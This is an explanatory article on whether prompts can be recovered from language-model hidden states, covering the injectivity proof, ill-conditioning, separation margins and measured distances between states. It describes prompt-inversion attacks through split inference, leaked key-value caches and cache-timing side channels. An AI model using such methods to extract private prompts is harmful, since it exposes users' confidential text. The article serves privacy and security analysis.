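# Ill-conditioned inversion and near-collisions in transformer representations

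## What does it take to recover a prompt from a model's hidden states?

A large language model is a program that reads a text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. The model represents the prompt as long lists of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms step by step. The list for one position in the text after a given layer is a *hidden state*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which look nothing like words. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes how system designers treat hidden states as a privacy boundary. They keep the text local and send only the hidden states, assuming that nobody can turn them back into words.

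*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) undermines that assumption. It proves that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, almost surely gives every distinct prompt a distinct hidden state. In exact arithmetic, someone with a stored copy of that state could therefore recover the prompt. But real models compute with rounded numbers, and a stored copy may also be compressed or noisy. Two states that differ in exact arithmetic can then be too close together to tell apart, which is called a *near-collision*. Inversion can also be *ill-conditioned*, meaning that running a layer backwards magnifies a tiny error into a large one. Working out how much of the theoretical uniqueness survives these two problems in practice starts with what a transformer does to a prompt.

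### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries. Each entry has its own vector, called its *embedding*, in a table that the model learned during training. Each token therefore enters the model as one of only about 128,000 vectors, out of the infinitely many in the same space.

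The embeddings then pass through a series of blocks. Each block contains an *attention* step, in which a position collects a weighted average of information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the *residual stream*, and a hidden state is a snapshot of it. *Normalization* steps rescale the vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. When applied to arbitrary vectors, attention and normalization are many-to-one, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. Normalization, for instance, gives very nearly the same result for a vector and its double, so many people expected transformers to lose information about their input.

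Most language models that generate text also obey *causal order*, which means that the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The *last-token state* is therefore the only single state that depends on the whole prompt. The *per-position states*, meaning the hidden states of all positions at one layer, contain much more information about the prompt.

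A prompt is easier to recover from the hidden states at every position than from the last one alone, because the tokens can be checked one at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of a, b and c and the prompt "a b". Someone with both states runs the model on each letter, finds that only "a" reproduces the first state, and then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the second. Their algorithm, SipIt, uses the same left-to-right search and takes at most about 1.3 million trials for a ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Someone with only the last-token state has no earlier states to check partial guesses against, and there are about 10^51 possible ten-token prompts.

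### How states leave the model

This matters mainly because hidden states often leave the processor's memory or remain there longer than the fraction of a second in which the model uses them.

In *split inference*, a phone or laptop runs the first few blocks of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. This is meant to reduce the device's workload and keep the text from the server. *RAC* (2026) explains that the device sends the hidden states of the full sequence while the model processes the prompt, then only one token's state per step while it generates the answer. A server operator who wants to recover the prompt therefore has its per-position states, which is the easier case for inversion. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds another recipient, an outside auditor who reads hidden states to catch factual errors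 or attempts to break a model's safety rules. The auditor could secretly keep the states and invert them later.

A *key-value cache* is another source. For every token, each attention step computes two vectors, a key and a value, by multiplying the normalized hidden state by fixed matrices. The system stores both because later tokens need them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually encrypt their traffic with users but move and store this cache in plaintext, because encrypting many gigabytes would slow the model too much. A leaked cache also has entries for every position, but they are keys and values rather than hidden states.

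Shared serving leaks prompts in a different way. Cloud services reuse cached entries when two prompts begin with the same tokens, regardless of which customer sent them (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026). An attacker can send guesses and watch for signs of reuse, such as a faster reply (*CachePrune*, 2026). The attacker learns only whether each guess matched and never sees a vector, so rounding and conditioning don't affect the attack. Luo and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical where the system matches blocks of 16 tokens, since the attacker must then guess a whole block at once.

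The last-token state tends to appear on its own where a system keeps one vector per text, such as in a search index or a log. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studies this single state.

### A unique answer can still be unstable

A map is *injective* if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Słowikowski and Majewski write that recovering a prompt is *well-posed* only if the map from prompts to states is injective. Injectivity is necessary but not sufficient, because in the usual mathematical sense, due to Jacques Hadamard, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Even a solution that changes continuously can change a thousand times as much as the data did.

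The smallest example is a matrix that acts on two numbers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.001 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a matrix acts on pairs of numbers, leaving the first unchanged and multiplying the second by 0.001. The factors 1 and 0.001 are its *singular values*, the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks its special directions. Neither is zero, so the matrix is injective. It maps (1, 1) to (1, 0.001). If the stored copy of that output picks up an error of 0.001 in the second number, it reads (1, 0.002). The exact inverse multiplies the second number by 1,000 and returns (1, 2), so an output error of 0.001 has become an input error of 1. The same error in the first number would have stayed at 0.001. The second number lies along a *poorly conditioned direction*, meaning that inversion greatly magnifies small errors in it.

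The *condition number* of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which is 1,000 in the example. Inversion can magnify *relative* error by at most this factor. The output error in the example was 0.1% of the output's length, and the input error was about 71% of the input's length, so inversion magnified the relative error roughly 700 times. If the input were (1, 0) instead, the same output error would be magnified by the full factor of 1,000.

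The matrix returns exactly the corrupted copy, (1, 0.002), for the input (1, 2), so no inversion formula can determine from the copy alone that the original input was (1, 1). Only outside knowledge about which inputs are plausible could help.

For small changes in its input, a transformer layer behaves like a matrix called the *Jacobian*, which lists how much each output number moves when each input number moves a little. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian to approximate the error in a layer's output as the error in its input multiplied by this matrix. An attacker who works backwards has to invert the Jacobian, and its small singular values then amplify any error in the output. The approximation holds only near one input. Swapping one token for another is a jump, so a layer that is badly conditioned for tiny changes may still keep the two tokens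 well apart.

### Choosing from a list instead of solving for a number

If the second input to the earlier matrix can only be a whole number, its possible outputs are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. A reader who knows this can pick the nearest possible output instead of using the inverse. With an output error of 0.0004, the inverse is off by 0.4, but picking the nearest output recovers the input exactly. With an error of 0.0006, the nearest output belongs to the neighbouring whole number, so the answer is off by 1. Discrete recovery is exact up to a threshold and then fails, whereas the error of continuous recovery grows steadily with the noise.

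The threshold depends on the distance between the outputs that can actually occur, and has little to do with the condition number itself. If the legitimate values were ten units apart instead of one, the reader could tolerate errors up to 0.005, even though the matrix and its condition number of 1,000 would be unchanged.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, turns that distance into a definition. Write $F(s)$ for the hidden state of prompt $s$ at some layer. The *separation margin* of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between the states of any two of them:

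$$m = \min_{s \neq s'} \lVert F(s) - F(s') \rVert$$

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the set of possible prompts is finite. If the map is injective, the margin is therefore greater than zero. von Strauss proves that half the margin is the exact limit on the error for which the states are guaranteed to remain distinct. No two states can become identical if each moves by less than this, but if they can move by half the margin or more, the two closest can meet at their midpoint. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for their token-by-token search. The search succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates for the next token, given the tokens already recovered.

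Half the margin is a worst-case figure, and random noise rarely comes close to the worst case. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random error typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the line between two given states, so it can be far longer than half the margin and still leave the right candidate nearest. Fan and colleagues state a theorem that a token cannot be recovered once the defender's noise pushes the reconstructed embedding past half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Recovery may fail beyond that distance, but the theorem is too strong, because an error that points away from all the other embeddings leaves the right one nearest however long the error is.

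A related measure asks how far the state moves for each token that changes. Count the positions at which two prompts of equal length differ, and divide the distance between their states by that count. The smallest ratio over all pairs is the *co-Lipschitz constant*:

$$\alpha = \min_{s \neq s'} \frac{\lVert F(s) - F(s') \rVert}{\text{number of differing tokens}}$$

Two prompts that differ in three tokens and whose states lie 0.6 apart contribute a ratio of 0.2. Any two distinct prompts of the same length differ in at least one token, so the margin of a set of same-length prompts is never smaller than its co-Lipschitz constant. The constant is more demanding than the margin, because two prompts with no token in common may have states that are far apart and still have a low ratio once that distance is divided by the number of differing tokens.

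Even with a list of the legitimate inputs, inverting the stored output before consulting the list can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that the only legitimate inputs to the matrix are (0, 0) and (1, 2), that the true one is (0, 0), and that the stored output reads (0, 0.002) because of noise. Inverting this output amplifies the noise and gives (0, 2), which is closer to (1, 2) than to the true input. If we instead apply the matrix to both candidates and compare the results with the stored output, the distances are 0.002 for (0, 0) and about 1 for (1, 2), so we pick the right one.

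Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, show the same effect on real text. Their method recovers the prompt one position at a time from the last layer's states. At each position it adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state is close to the stored one, looks up the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector, and runs these through the model one by one until a token reproduces the stored state. With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Some of that gain comes from the extra steps, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list reached about 84%. The rest comes from the longer list, which suggests that the continuous search often ended near the right token but closer to others, and that the forward check then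 found the right one further down the list.

Luo and colleagues found a starker contrast in attacks on key-value caches. One attack recovers the attention input vector by inverting the matrix that produced the keys or values. This works for the first layer of the older LLaMA-7B, where those matrices are square. Many newer models save memory by using keys and values with fewer numbers than the hidden state, so many input vectors fit the same cache entry and inversion cannot determine which one produced it. On the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered text had no overlap with the original (a ROUGE-L score of 0, where 1 is a perfect match). Their other attack runs candidate tokens forward and compares the results with the leaked cache, so it only needs cache entries to differ between candidates, not between all possible vectors. On the same model, it scored 0.994 at the first, middle and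 last layers.

To get that last score, the attacker first ran known texts through the model to learn how close a true match comes. With a generic cut-off, the score at the middle layer was only 0.443. This cut-off accepts about one in 770 wrong tokens. Even at that rate, if the right token is the 64th candidate, the attacker reaches it without accepting a wrong one first only about 92% of the time, and one wrong token spoils the comparison for every later position.

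### Uniqueness, computation and noise

People use "invertible" even when a prompt has a unique hidden state that nobody knows how to invert, or when an inversion works on a clean copy of the state but fails on a noisy one. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, separates the meanings. No ordinary transformer is invertible in the strict sense, which covers arbitrary input vectors. Practically every model is invertible on a finite collection of texts, because that requires only that no two texts share an output. Badger considers the term useful when it means that someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

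By that standard, recovery from the last-token state is poor. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the single last-token state of small language models. The decoder got 5.01% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.67% for an untrained one. The same procedure recovered 33.5% from a transformer trained to reproduce its input, so the decoders can recover text from some last-token states. Still, we can't tell from a decoder's failure why it failed. The missing tokens may be present in the state in a form that the decoder never learned to read, or they may sit in differences so small that rounding has erased them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers the last-token state, but they leave an efficient method for inverting it alone to future work.

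Computation is much less of an obstacle when the hidden state at each position is available. Dong and colleagues recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

As noise increases, recovery appears to stay accurate up to a threshold and then collapse, as it would if tokens were being chosen from a finite list. Fan and colleagues added random noise to the per-position states from the fifth block's output in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and then reconstructed the prompts. They recovered 99.8% of tokens correctly at their weakest noise setting and 94.5% at a setting a thousand times higher. Another tenfold increase reduced recovery to 3.6%, by which point the noise had also ruined the model's answers. The threshold depends on the model. At the same noise level, they still recovered 78.7% of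 tokens from Falcon3-1B.

An attacker with a short enough list of candidate prompts can identify the right one even from the last-token state. Bell gave an attacker a noisy last-token state from the middle of Mistral-7B and a list of 500 candidate texts that included the true prompt. For several kinds of noise, each strong enough that the model's next-word predictions bore little resemblance to the originals, the attacker still picked the right text 93 to 95% of the time. The attack depends on having such a list, as an attacker does when checking whether a user sent one of a few hundred known documents. Without a list, the attacker has to search all the prompts the user could have written.

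## What does the proof that prompts have unique hidden states establish?

Nikolaou and colleagues presented their theorem at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. It concerns the last-token state, so a single vector has to distinguish every prompt that fits in the model's context window. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-token state of prompt $s$ after the final layer. Training starts from random parameters and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent, each of which shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the prediction error. With probability one over the random start,

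$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the maximum length. "With probability one", or "almost surely", still allows exceptions. A random real number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not exactly 0.5, although 0.5 is a possible value.

### The proof with a single parameter

Imagine a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two prompts, A and B, whose states are the numbers $\theta^2$ and $\theta + 2$. The squared distance between them is

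$$h(\theta) = (\theta^2 - \theta - 2)^2 = (\theta - 2)^2(\theta + 1)^2$$

The prompts collide only at $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = -1$. A $\theta$ drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value.

The proof uses the fact that transformers are *real-analytic* functions of their parameters, meaning that near every point the function equals a power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms). This avoids having to solve for the parameter values that cause collisions, which nobody can do for a model with billions of parameters. If an analytic function of one variable is zero on an interval, however short, all its derivatives are zero there too, so its power series is zero and the function is zero everywhere. Such a function is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only at isolated points. With many parameters, the zeros of a function that isn't zero everywhere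 can form curves and surfaces, but these have no volume, or *measure zero*. Functions that aren't analytic can be zero on an interval without being zero everywhere. For example, the function that returns $\theta$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise is zero for every negative $\theta$ but not for positive ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues check that each part of a transformer is analytic. Attention uses exponentials and division by a positive sum, normalization divides by a square root that a small added constant keeps above zero, and the rest consists of sums, products and smooth activation functions. Combinations of analytic functions are also analytic, so for any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set of measure zero.

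A single parameter setting that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. In the toy model, $\theta = 0$ gives the states 0 and 2. For a real transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues build a setting by hand. They set every block's weights to zero if the prompts end in different tokens, so that each embedding passes through unchanged, and give the two final tokens different embeddings. They give the two final positions different position vectors instead if the prompts have different lengths.

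Separating prompts that differ only before the last word, such as "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", requires an attention head. The head makes the last position attend almost entirely to the second word, and the embeddings make that word contribute something for "cat" and nothing for "dog". As printed, this construction fails for pairs such as "the cat sat" and "the sat sat", because it gives "cat" and "sat" the same embedding. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

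The proof can use a different hand-built parameter setting for each pair of prompts. Since the vocabulary and context length are finite, there are finitely many pairs. Each pair has zero probability of colliding, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The same reasoning applies to every earlier layer, because the first few blocks of a transformer form a smaller transformer.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result for transformers with random parameters. Their result applies only at initialization and concerns the states at all positions taken together. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it guarantees two prompts have different states at the position where their tokens differ, but not that their last-token states differ.

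### Why training does not create collisions

Training could break uniqueness by moving many starting values onto one where prompts collide. Suppose the toy model's training loss is $(\theta - 2)^2/2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then moves $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta(\theta - 2)$. With $\eta = 1$, every starting value lands on 2, where A and B collide. With $\eta = 0.5$, the step halves the distance to 2. An interval of starting values shrinks to half its length but never to a point, so the distribution of $\theta$ remains continuous and the probability of hitting 2 remains zero.

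With many parameters, the danger is a step that flattens a region with volume into one without. The determinant of the step's Jacobian gives the factor by which the step scales small volumes. Since this determinant is also an analytic function of the parameters, one setting where it differs from zero is again enough. Nikolaou and colleagues set every parameter to zero and obtain

$$\det = (1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2)^d$$

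where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state and $w$ is the difference between a uniform prediction over the vocabulary and the correct one. The length of $w$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Steps can therefore flatten volume only on a set of measure zero, whichever batches of training text they use.

This guarantee covers any fixed number of steps, but the states can still draw closer together. If the toy model starts at $\theta = 3$ and takes 50 steps with $\eta = 0.5$, its parameter ends up about $9 \times 10^{-16}$ above 2. The states of A and B then differ by about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. This difference satisfies the theorem, but someone with a rounded copy of the states couldn't use it to tell A from B. Real training need not behave this way. von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and, after adjusting for the size of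 the states, saw no systematic drift in the separation margin.

### The assumptions and where real models depart from them

The proof requires:

- analytic components throughout the model;
- initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, so that no single value has positive probability;
- a finite vocabulary and a finite context length;
- finitely many gradient steps, with sizes between 0 and 1, on the usual next-token loss;
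- hidden states with at least four entries and at least one attention head per block.

The last condition is trivial for any modern model. For the first, Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed the activation functions of 18 models, including Llama-3, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and found them all analytic. The theorem still doesn't directly cover the seven mixture-of-experts models in the survey, among them Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, although the paper concludes that it covers all 18. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks, chosen by a hard ranking. A tiny change in the parameters can alter the choice and make the output jump, which an analytic function can't do. Uniqueness may well hold for these models too, but proving it would require an argument for each pattern of choices.

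Słowikowski and Majewski write that GPT-2 satisfies all the conditions. Its architecture does, but its initial parameters have no density over the whole parameter space, because the biases start at exactly zero and the scale factors in the normalization steps at exactly one, as is common practice. The argument at initialization still holds, because the hand-built settings work with those same fixed values. The argument about training doesn't carry over directly, because the possible starting points form a flat slice that has no volume to preserve.

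The formal model also uses learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral instead use *rotary* encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in attention by an angle that depends on position but don't alter the values that attention averages. With rotary encodings, the uniqueness result can fail. For example, if a model adds no start-of-text marker, a prompt of one token and a prompt of the same token twice collide for all parameters. Every position begins with the same vector, and averaging identical values gives that same value whatever the attention weights are, so the hidden states remain identical at every position and every layer. A start-of-text marker, which Llama's tokenizer adds by default, removes this collision because attention then averages two different values, in proportions that differ between the two prompts.

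Nikolaou and colleagues describe exceptions that someone could engineer. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes no hidden state. Two identical position vectors can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress every other signal about position. In exact arithmetic, random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing either case, so these exceptions matter mainly if someone deliberately edits the parameters.

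### The set of colliding models

von Strauss restates the theorem as a picture of the space of all possible parameters. For each pair of prompts and each layer, some set of parameter settings makes the pair collide. The union of these sets over all pairs is the *collision discriminant* of that layer. In the toy model it consists of the two points $-1$ and 2.

He proves that, for each layer, either no parameter setting gives every prompt a distinct state, or the settings that do form an *open* and *dense* set. Open means that a small enough change to an injective model leaves it injective. Dense means that every model with collisions has an injective model arbitrarily close to it. The repeated-token example is a case of the first possibility, so for a rotary model without a start marker, the theorem is useful only if the set of prompts excludes such pairs.

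Von Strauss also extends the argument about training from plain gradient descent to optimizers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and is a standard choice for language models. Each update must be *non-singular*, meaning that it never moves a set of starting points with positive volume into a set with zero volume. His analysis excludes training that clips weights or gradients, projects parameters back into an allowed region, or updates them in low precision. For example, clipping weights to the range from $-1$ to 1 changes every weight above 1 to exactly 1.

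Strictly speaking, real training always violates this condition. As von Strauss notes, a computer stores parameters in finite precision, so they lie on a finite grid and every update is singular. If the toy model rounds its parameter to the nearest whole number, all values between 1.5 and 2.5 become 2. A collision that had probability zero now has the probability of that interval. A finer grid shortens the interval, but its length never reaches zero. The random start has the same problem, since a computer also draws the initial parameters from a finite set of numbers.

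None of this makes collisions likely. A model with billions of parameters still has an enormous number of possible settings on a 16-bit grid, and nobody has given a reason why training should favour the ones that produce collisions. But the theorem no longer supports the claim that a trained model avoids those settings, which rests instead on plausibility and on tests of actual models.

### How close to a collision a model can be

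If the parameters are exact and no two prompts collide, the separation margin is positive. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the margin is positive among candidates for the next token, but they don't give a positive lower bound for it.

In the toy model, $\theta = 2.0001$ gives the states 4.00040001 and 4.0001, which are about 0.0003 apart. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the states have a 1 in 600 chance of lying within 0.01 of each other. The probability of an exact collision is zero for each pair of prompts, so it remains zero over any finite number of pairs. But if each pair has even a small positive chance of a near-collision, the expected number of near-collisions grows with the number of pairs. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ pairs of ten-token prompts, so even a one-in-a-billion chance per pair would make near-collisions abundant.

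High dimension may also help keep states apart. If the states were independent random points in a 4,096-dimensional ball, the chance that two of them were closer than 90% of the ball's radius would be below $10^{-187}$, and near-collisions would be unlikely even among $10^{102}$ pairs. But real states aren't independent, because a model has to treat similar prompts similarly, so how close they come has to be measured.

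No fixed positive lower bound on the margin could hold with probability one under the theorem's assumptions. A Gaussian initialization gives positive probability to every region of parameter space, including the region around a model in which two tokens share an embedding. The margin is zero for that model and varies continuously with the parameters, so for any positive bound, a randomly initialized model has some chance, however small, of having a smaller margin. A useful bound would instead have to hold with high probability and depend on the architecture and prompt length.

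*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) contains a bound in the opposite direction. It considers two endings of $n$ tokens that share their last token, both placed after the same opening text of $m$ tokens. The distance between the resulting outputs is at most

$$C\,\frac{n}{m}$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on the texts. Attention explains the pattern, since it averages over all positions and a longer shared opening dilutes the few that differ. With endings of ten tokens, the bound is $C/100$ after an opening of 1,000 tokens and $C/10{,}000$ after one of 100,000.

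The constant may be very large, because a trained attention head can concentrate on a few positions, which limits dilution. The bound may therefore be too weak to matter in practice at ordinary lengths. But it does rule out a single positive margin that holds for prompts of every length, at least for the transformers the lemma covers. The uniqueness theorem requires a finite context length, and increasing that length cannot raise the margin, because longer prompts only add new pairs.

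The theorem also gives no error bound for an inverse. Uniqueness means that a lookup table from states to prompts exists, but the table has no entry for a state with a small error. Errors below half the margin are harmless, but we can use this guarantee only if we know the margin.

Later extensions have the same limitation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a version of the theorem for the model's output, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Two prompts that both make "dog" the most likely continuation would almost surely still produce different probabilities. The sketch keeps all the assumptions of the original theorem, and the difference could be far too small to survive rounding.

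*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies the theorem to *activation steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. It argues that the steered states almost surely don't match those of any prompt. This is plausible because the set of prompts is finite, so a steered state would have to land exactly on one of finitely many points to match. It could still land so close to one that a monitor reading rounded states couldn't tell the two apart.

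### What a failed probe means

Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to test whether a model represents some property of its input. Nikolaou and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that if a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Słowikowski and Majewski similarly treat efficient computation as the difficulty that remains once uniqueness is established.

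If the states are exact, any property of the prompt, such as whether it contains a person's name, can in principle be read from a state that identifies the prompt. But the theorem also holds for an untrained model with random parameters, whose states almost surely identify every prompt too. The presence of this information therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything about names, or that its later layers could use the information. Uniqueness also implies little about how much a decoder can extract. Badger's decoders recovered about 5% of tokens from last-token states, whether or not the model was trained.

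The conclusion doesn't follow for the rounded states that a probe receives. Suppose that a state is a single number, and its twentieth decimal place records whether the prompt contains a name. Rounding the number to seven decimal places removes that digit, so no probe trained on the rounded copies could recover the answer from it. The information is missing from the data, even though the theorem is true of the exact number.

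Nikolaou and colleagues recognize the difference between exact and stored states. Their proofs concern exact equality, but in their experiments they count two states as colliding if all entries agree within a small tolerance, because exact equality may not be a meaningful test for floating-point numbers. They found no collisions by that standard. They leave to further study how robust inversion is to noise and quantization.

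Rounding could explain a particular failed probe if the error in the stored copies is large enough compared with the distance between the relevant prompts' states.

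## How far apart are the hidden states of different prompts?

Rounding can make two prompts indistinguishable if their hidden states in a trained model are close enough. Two studies measured the distances between last-token states on large samples of ordinary text, and neither found a collision at the models' normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for the smallest distance among billions of pairs, and von Strauss studied how distances change with depth, prompt length and model family.

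### The closest pairs among 100,000 prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections (C4 and The Pile) and Python code on GitHub. They ran every prompt through each model and computed the distance between the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each of four models. The final column comes from another table in the paper, where they compare three of these models with quantized versions and label the unquantized ones as 32-bit.

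| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Last layer, 32-bit column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 | 8.780 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 | not given |

Even the smallest distance in the table is a thousand times larger than 0.000001, the collision threshold marked in their plots. Distances in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models also stayed well above this threshold at every layer.

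The two last-layer columns should agree if they describe the same models and prompts, but Llama's figure doubles while the other two fall slightly. The paper doesn't explain this. A different draw of prompts is the simplest explanation, because a single pair sets the minimum. Lower precision in the first table is a less likely cause of Llama's smaller figure, since random rounding errors tend to push two nearby points apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. A copying error is also possible, as 1.274 is Mistral's figure in one table and Llama's in the other. The paper's inspection of some of Llama's closest pairs also gives 1.274 as the distance for one of them, which matches the 32-bit column. Whatever the cause, these minima are uncertain by a factor of about two.

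The first-layer distances are probably so small because many prompts end in the same token. In a model such as Llama, the last position of these prompts starts from the same embedding, and only attention can bring in differences from earlier in the text. Two further tests fit this explanation. In one, Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different Wikipedia openings before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The smallest distances in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.046 at the first layer, 0.733 at the middle and 6.227 at the last. In the other, they wrote translation exercises that differed only in the separator between a word and its translation, such as an arrow or a colon. These prompts end in the separator, and their smallest distances at the same three layers were 0.694, 1.632 and 4.202.

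The different separators were thus about 15 times further apart than the different openings at the first layer, but closer together at the last. Mistral and Phi showed the same reversal. The fox test had about 50 million pairs and the separator test about 140,000. A larger sample usually has a smaller minimum, so the difference in sample size explains some of the gap at the first layer, but it can't explain the reversal.

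### Every possible next token

A random sample might miss collisions, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest, extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

That count fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary of 262,144 tokens gives about 34.4 billion pairs of continuations for each prompt, or 344 billion for ten prompts. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give about 13 billion for ten prompts.

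The count also implies that they compared continuations only within the same prompt. Two such continuations always end in different tokens, whose embeddings already differ. A near-collision seems more likely between two very similar prompts followed by the same token. For Gemma, the ten prompts give only about 12 million pairs with the same final token, so checking them would have added almost nothing to the computation.

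For token-by-token recovery, however, the right comparison is between continuations of the same prompt. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 prompts, tried 1,000 next tokens after each, and found the smallest distance between the resulting hidden states. Averaged over the prompts, this distance was 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the twelfth. By the half-distance rule, a search restricted to those 1,000 tokens could tolerate an error of about 0.9 at the first layer for a typical prompt. The full vocabulary is about 50 times as large and would probably contain closer pairs.

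### Why distances grow with depth

The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B grows 620-fold between the first layer and the last. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret the same trend in GPT-2 as deeper blocks sharpening the distinctions between prompts. But some of the growth is only a change of scale, because the vectors get longer as successive blocks add to the residual stream. Suppose two states, (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2), are about 0.2 apart. If later blocks make both ten times longer, they are about 2 apart, although the angle between them hasn't changed.

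von Strauss separated scale from geometry by dividing distances by the average length, or *norm*, of the states at each layer. He collected 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages and used the first 512 tokens of those that were long enough. The models were Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. For each prompt he found the distance to its nearest neighbour, and he reported as the margin the distance that 1% of prompts fall below.

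This margin grew with depth, and so did the average norm, often rising sharply in the final layers. The margin divided by the norm stayed roughly flat, so most of the growth in his margins reflects longer vectors. The 620-fold growth in the table could still include some real separation, since it concerns the single closest pair and Nikolaou and colleagues didn't adjust for the norm. The fox prompts suggest that it does, because attention has to separate them over many layers.

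Whether longer vectors help depends on the type of error. Noise of a fixed size does less harm when the states are longer and further apart. Floating-point rounding error, however, is roughly proportional to the number being rounded, so a state that is ten times longer also has about ten times the rounding error. Scale alone therefore doesn't make deeper layers less sensitive to rounding.

Model size may involve a similar effect. Raw distances rose with size in the Gemma 3 models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested. In von Strauss's normalized measurements, models of different sizes within a family had similar margins. The margins differed more clearly between families, and Llama's were generally larger than Qwen's. Von Strauss didn't test Gemma, so nobody has yet checked whether its distances still rise with size after normalization.

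Von Strauss found a normalized margin of about 0.2, or a fifth of the average norm, for the small GPT-2 he trained. Rounding a state to *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, moves it by only about 0.15% of its length. A single rounding of the stored state is therefore harmless outside the closest 1% of prompts in that sample. Errors that build up during computation can be larger, and the closest 1% could be much closer than 0.2.

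### Longer prompts

Longer prompts didn't bring the states of natural texts closer together in either study. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the smallest, average and largest distances rose quickly at short lengths and then levelled off. Von Strauss compared prompts of 16 to 512 tokens and found that normalized margins at the last layer stayed fairly stable.

His sets of longer prompts are smaller, however, because fewer texts have enough tokens to qualify. Nearest neighbours tend to be further apart in smaller sets, which could hide a real decline in the margin.

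Von Strauss's estimate of the co-Lipschitz constant, the distance between hidden states per differing token, fell with prompt length, especially in the larger models. For each layer, he sampled 50,000 random pairs of prompts, divided each distance by the number of differing tokens, and took the 1st percentile of the ratios. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so he was dividing by almost 512 for the longest prompts and almost 16 for the shortest. The ratio would fall about 32-fold even if the distances stayed the same, so the estimate can't support his conclusion that models separate long prompts less strongly for each token that changes.

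In his GPT-2 result, for example, the normalized constant was about 0.002. Two unrelated 512-token texts would give the same value if their states were one average norm apart. Measuring the effect of a one-token edit would require pairs that differ in one token, and a random sample of reviews and web pages has hardly any. It also has few pairs with a long shared opening, where attention could dilute a small difference most.

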